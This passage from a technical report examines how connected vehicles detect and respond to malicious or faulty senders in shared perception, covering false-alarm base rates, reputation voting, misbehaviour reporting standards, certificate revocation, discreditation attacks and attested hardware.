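If one sender in 10,000 is malicious, the share of flags that point to an attacker is 0.000095 divided by 0.05509, or 0.17 percent, which is about one flag in 580. The next table shows how strongly this share depends on the proportion of malicious senders.

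| Malicious senders | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17% |

The first row matches the MADE experiment, with one attacker among three senders. Nobody knows what share of senders on real roads are attackers, but it is surely far lower. CP-Guard+ had a much lower false positive rate of 0.09 percent on its own test data, but even at that rate, about nine in ten flags would be wrong if one sender in 10,000 were an attacker.

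The ego agent can wait for more evidence before excluding a sender, for example by requiring flags in at least eight of ten frames. If errors are independent across frames, an honest sender fails this test about three times in a billion, while the test catches 98.8 percent of attackers that send false data in every frame. More than 99.9 percent of exclusions would then be right, even if only one sender in 10,000 were an attacker. The drawback is a delay of about a second, so an attack that lasts half a second never leads to exclusion.

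But errors in consecutive frames are rarely independent. Suppose nine tenths of the false flags are random and the rest come from faults that last the whole second. Then, in any given second, 0.55 percent of honest senders fail all ten frames, and fewer than 2 percent of exclusions remove a real attacker. Requiring a flag in all ten frames would not help, because these senders fail in every frame. Missed attacks cluster in the same way, since a false car that passes the test in one frame looks much the same in the next. Zhao and colleagues report rates for single frames only, so it is unclear how much MADE would gain from waiting for repeated flags.

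### Why honest agents disagree

Small errors in position can make two honest agents contradict each other. If a sender's heading is wrong by 1 degree, a car 50 metres away appears 0.87 metres to the side of its true position. For a car 2 metres wide, the IoU with the true box falls to 0.39. Delay has a similar effect. A car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 1.5 metres in 100 milliseconds. If the car is 4 metres long and the delay is not corrected, the IoU is 0.45. Both values are below the common threshold of 0.5.

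Lost packets leave holes in the feature map the ego agent receives. If the software fills a hole with zeros and averages the map with the ego agent's own, the ego agent's features there are halved. The model's confidence in a car it had detected clearly may then drop, and this kind of drop counts as a sign of an attack in MADE's match loss.

Agents can also disagree when all their data arrive intact. A roadside unit on a pole sees the roofs of cars but a car's LiDAR sees mostly the sides of other cars. When agents use different models, translating feature maps between the models also adds errors.

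A badly calibrated sensor or a slow clock repeats its error in every frame, so combining frames does not remove the error. Whether a flag on such a sender is a false alarm depends on who acts on it. The ego agent may be better off without the data, whatever the cause. An authority that can ban the car needs to know whether the cause is a fault or an attack, because a faulty car only needs to be repaired.

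Better fusion can reduce the disagreement. *Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks* (Zhang, Mao and Feng, 2026), a study funded by the US Department of Transportation, presents a perception model called SCORPION. The model reconstructs features lost with missing packets, compensates for position errors by looking for matching features in neighbouring places, and corrects for timing. With 80 percent of the data lost, it was 3.1 to 7.5 percent more accurate than the next best method on three datasets, including the real recordings of DAIR-V2X. With packet loss, position errors and delay combined, it led by between 2 and 5 points of AP.

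A model that tolerates misaligned features should cause fewer false alarms, but it might also accept a deliberate half-metre shift more readily. The study doesn't test this, because its tests had no malicious senders.

### Evidence outside simulation

Results are mostly worse on real recordings than in simulation. PoseGuard caught a smaller share of attacks on V2X-Real than on OPV2V, and MADE lost most of the benefit of an honest roadside unit on DAIR-V2X. None of these experiments provides false alarm rates from weeks of ordinary driving, which are needed to estimate how many flags would be correct on the road.

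The study by Zhang, Mao and Feng also tests an attack detector on real traffic data, using vehicle paths from a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The U.S. Department of Transportation's summary of the study, *A Cybersecurity-Enhanced Connected and Automated Vehicle System Achieved up to 96 Percent* (2026), reports that the detector was up to 96 percent accurate. However, the two attacks are simulated, and neither falsifies shared sensor data.

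In the first attack, a projector creates phantom objects that slow down a car's camera software. The simulation represents this by making the car plan its path as if the other vehicle did not exist. The second attack floods the radio channel and delays messages by up to a second. Zhang, Mao and Feng took 278 pairs of vehicles, each with one entering the roundabout and one already in it. They calculated how an automated car would have driven under each attack and searched for timings that were both dangerous and brief.

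The detector runs on roadside equipment. One model predicts how the entering car would normally drive, and a second compares the prediction with what the car does. The next table shows the results when the detector ran during the manoeuvre. The warning time is the average interval from detection until the time to collision fell below half a second.

| Attack | Missed attacks | False alarms | Warning time |
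|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed camera software | 2 of 38 | 1 of 37 | 1.4 s |
| Flooded radio channel | 2 of 28 | 2 of 28 | 0.4 s |

The samples are too small to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. One false alarm in 37 cases is compatible with a true rate from 0.1 to 14 percent, and two in 28 is compatible with 1 to 24 percent. The researchers also kept only attacks that nearly caused a crash, which should be the easiest to recognise from a car's movements.

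This detector flags the victim's driving, so it cannot identify a malicious sender, but it doesn't rely on data from any of the vehicles and could in principle notice a car braking for an object that does not exist. However, a warning half a second before a collision is late, and an attack that only causes needless braking may never bring the time to collision that low.

There appear to be no published tests of malicious-agent detectors for drones or ground robots, even in simulation. The closest experiment is Tu and colleagues' attack on images of a tabletop.

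The results for cars may not carry over to drones. If a drone's estimate of its own tilt is wrong by 2 degrees while it looks straight down from 50 metres, everything it reports on the ground shifts by 1.7 metres, almost the width of a car. Honest drones could therefore disagree far more than honest cars, so a detector would need looser thresholds. CAD would need a new design for drones because it finds free space by fitting a plane to the road.

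### What the ego agent can do at once

The mildest response to a flag affects only the disputed place. If a detector flags a report that the crossing behind the delivery truck is empty, the ego agent can treat the crossing as unknown and slow down, as it would have without any messages. If the flag is wrong, the car loses a few seconds. Because over 99 percent of single-frame flags are wrong, only a minor, reversible response like this is sensible.

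Rejecting only the suspect part of a message requires a detector that locates the problem, as CAD and PoseGuard do. ROBOSAC and MADE accept or reject a message as a whole, so the ego agent has to drop the sender and lose its data about every other place. If the ego agent instead halves the weight of the sender's feature map, a pedestrian may vanish from the detections rather than be detected with half the confidence. Reducing trust by degrees works better in late fusion, where each reported object can carry its own trust score.

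Longer-lasting measures can also vary in severity. In *CATS*, Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2025) propose a system in which cars vote on each other and a central authority classes each car as trusted, untrusted or banned. Other cars use data from trusted cars and reject everything from banned ones. They check data from untrusted cars without acting on it, so those cars can earn back their reputation.

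A car votes only when its own sensors can confirm or contradict a report. The authority divides time into 20-second windows. It warns a car the first time a window contains a vote against that car, and bans the car if this happens in another window before the warning expires. The warning is meant to protect honest cars from a ban over a single mistake.

The researchers simulated rush hour in Berlin and Boston with more than 27,000 connected cars on the road at a time. On average, the authority banned a misbehaving car within 58 seconds. In the Boston simulation with 2 percent of cars misbehaving, 0.04 percent of bad messages got through, compared with 0.57 percent when the system had no untrusted group. Adding this intermediate response therefore stopped most of the remaining bad messages, while the share of good messages lost stayed at 0.29 percent.

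In the simulation, faulty cars caused more wrongful exclusions than malicious ones did. Receivers dropped 0.49 percent of good messages when 4 percent of cars were malicious and 1 percent were faulty, and 1.03 percent when those shares were swapped. The faulty cars vote against every car they meet, while the malicious ones vote honestly to avoid attention.

In this simulation, the mistaken votes come only from cars with faulty sensors. Asavisanu and colleagues acknowledge that other cars' perception software can also register an object wrongly, but they treat this as rare. A detector with MADE's error rate would raise about 11 false flags against an honest neighbour in each 20-second window. CATS limits how often one car can vote against others, but on a busy road there are always new voters, so an honest car could soon collect a warning and then a ban. The voting rules need a much more reliable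 check than the detectors provide in a single frame.

### Reporting a sender to an authority

ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), a European standard, defines how a car reports a suspicious sender. The car first checks incoming messages itself and decides whether a result is worth reporting. The report must contain the original message, the checks it failed and any other evidence those checks require. The car signs the report with one of its temporary certificates, encrypts it and uploads it when it has a connection, if necessary through a diagnostic port at a garage. A misbehaviour authority then examines the evidence and decides what to do.

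Reporting is too slow to protect the car that sends the report. ETSI states that the process does not run in real time, and its standard does not cover the car's immediate reaction. ETSI also counts faulty senders as misbehaving, so a reported sender is not necessarily malicious.

The standard has data structures for reporting the American Basic Safety Message and two European message types, which carry a vehicle's status and hazard warnings, but none specifically for shared detections. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Pre-standardization study on Misbehavior Detection; Release 2* (2020) already had an annex on this kind of misbehaviour, with a list of open issues.

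Feature maps would be even harder to report. To check whether a map is malicious, the authority would also need the reporting car's own map from the same moment and the perception model that combined the two. For DiscoNet, ten frames from both cars take up about 21 MB uncompressed. The reporting car's map would also reveal its surroundings, although the standard tries to protect reporters' privacy.

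Cars would also have to filter their flags before reporting them. At 1.65 false flags per second each, 27,000 cars would produce about 160 million false flags per hour.

The American system, described by Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018) in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, has a similar procedure. A registration authority mixes reports from several cars before passing them on, so that the misbehaviour authority cannot follow a reporter's route. The misbehaviour authority looks for patterns across the reports, investigates and can revoke the reported sender's certificates.

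### Taking away a sender's certificates

*Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024), a white paper from the industry association 5GAA, lists four ways to suspend a car. The IEEE 1609.2 standard covers the revocation lists in the second and third rows of the table, and IEEE 1609.2.1 covers the activation codes in the fourth.

| Measure | Effect on the car | How the authority reinstates it |
|---|---|---|
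| Pause new certificates | keeps sending until its current certificates expire | resumes issuing them |
| Revoke individual certificates | receivers reject the listed ones, but any others still work | issues new ones |
| Revoke all certificates | receivers reject all of them from a set date | creates a new series, which takes much more work |
| Withhold activation codes | cannot unlock the certificates stored for the next period | sends an unlocking value |

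Revocation lists burden every receiver, and 5GAA warns that a list with millions of entries could slow down even the most capable devices. Activation codes avoid this problem but require every honest car to collect codes regularly.

Europe's standards rely on the first measure. *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) points out that a malicious car can therefore keep sending after detection until its last temporary certificate expires. These certificates can last for weeks. The paper proposes having the car revoke itself, using a protected chip that holds the keys and deletes them when the authority orders it to. The car's owner might block such an order, so the chip also relies on time signals from the authority. The researchers proved that revocation takes effect within a fixed time even if an attacker delays or drops the orders.

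Even fast revocation must wait for a decision. According to 5GAA, a full cycle of detection and response can take a week, and it may be reasonable to do nothing about misbehaviour that lasts less than a day. An attack at a junction lasts seconds, so revocation can stop a repeat offender but cannot protect the first victim. In 5GAA's example ratings, local and brief misbehaviour rates only "medium" even if it injures someone and is difficult to detect, the same rating as a needless emergency stop.

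5GAA also says that the systems now being deployed do not specify which conduct leads to which measure. An honest owner's car with a faulty sensor could therefore get a software update in one region and lose all its certificates in another.

### How false accusations could help an attacker

An attacker can turn these procedures against honest cars. CAD needs at least one honest witness to expose a false car in a side street. If the attacker first gets that witness banned, the false car becomes much harder to detect.

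Under CATS, two malicious cars can ban an honest one by voting against it in separate windows. Asavisanu and colleagues argue that this attack is hard to repeat on a large scale because both cars then lose the right to vote against anyone for longer than the victim is banned. The penalty offers little protection against an attacker who only needs to remove one honest observer at one junction.

An attacker can also discredit an honest car without a vote or a valid certificate. *Targeted Discreditation Attack against Trust Management in Connected Vehicles* (Twardokus, Ponicki and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this on a testbed with real radios. A jammer detects the victim's temporary identity at the start of a message, then transmits for less than half a millisecond to corrupt the signature. Receivers can detect that the signature is invalid but not the cause, so a reputation system attributes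 the fault to the victim. Two minutes of jamming were enough to discredit an honest car. According to the paper, jamming a fifth of the messages in a five-minute period can suffice, which is about 600 messages at ten per second.

The attack works best against local reputation scores. ETSI's standard requires evidence that the accused car sent the message, and a message with a broken signature cannot provide that evidence. An authority that follows this rule should reject reports based on such messages, but neighbouring cars might still ignore the victim.

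*Blackchain* (2017), a paper on holding connected vehicles accountable, adds that the authority should also be able to recognise an attack on the revocation system. This will be difficult for shared perception, because a framed honest car and a malicious car that denies sending false data can both point to a neighbouring car that reports something different.

### Preventing falsification with attested hardware

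Protected hardware could stop some attacks before a detector has to find them. In remote attestation, a chip proves cryptographically to other devices which software is running. If a car encodes its LiDAR data inside this protected environment and signs the feature map there, its owner cannot add a perturbation afterwards. This would block PGD, SOMBRA and PosePert, which all depend on sending values the attacker chooses.

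The attacker could still feed false data into the encoder, because the sensors lie outside the protected hardware. But attestation would make attacks on intermediate fusion less reliable. In tests by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, false LiDAR points run through an unmodified encoder succeeded less than half as often as changes to the feature map. Attestation offers no such gain in early fusion, because the attacker needs only false points. Sensors that sign their own measurements would prevent the attacker from injecting false data after measurement, but the attacker could still place a fake object in front of the sensor or fire laser pulses at it.

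The overhead depends on how much the hardware has to protect. Scopelliti and colleagues note that security chips certified for cars have been available since 2018. These chips can store keys and sign messages, but running a neural network on more than a million LiDAR points per second in a protected environment is a much larger task. Encrypting the data between components also takes time. Zhang, Mao and Feng rejected full encryption of video from remotely driven cars because of the computation and delay, and instead embedded a small encrypted watermark in each frame. The watermark protects video on its way to a trusted operator, so it would not stop a malicious car from falsifying the scene before adding the mark.

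A group that accepts only attested senders loses the viewpoints of older cars without the required hardware, but if it accepts those cars too, an attacker can use one of them.
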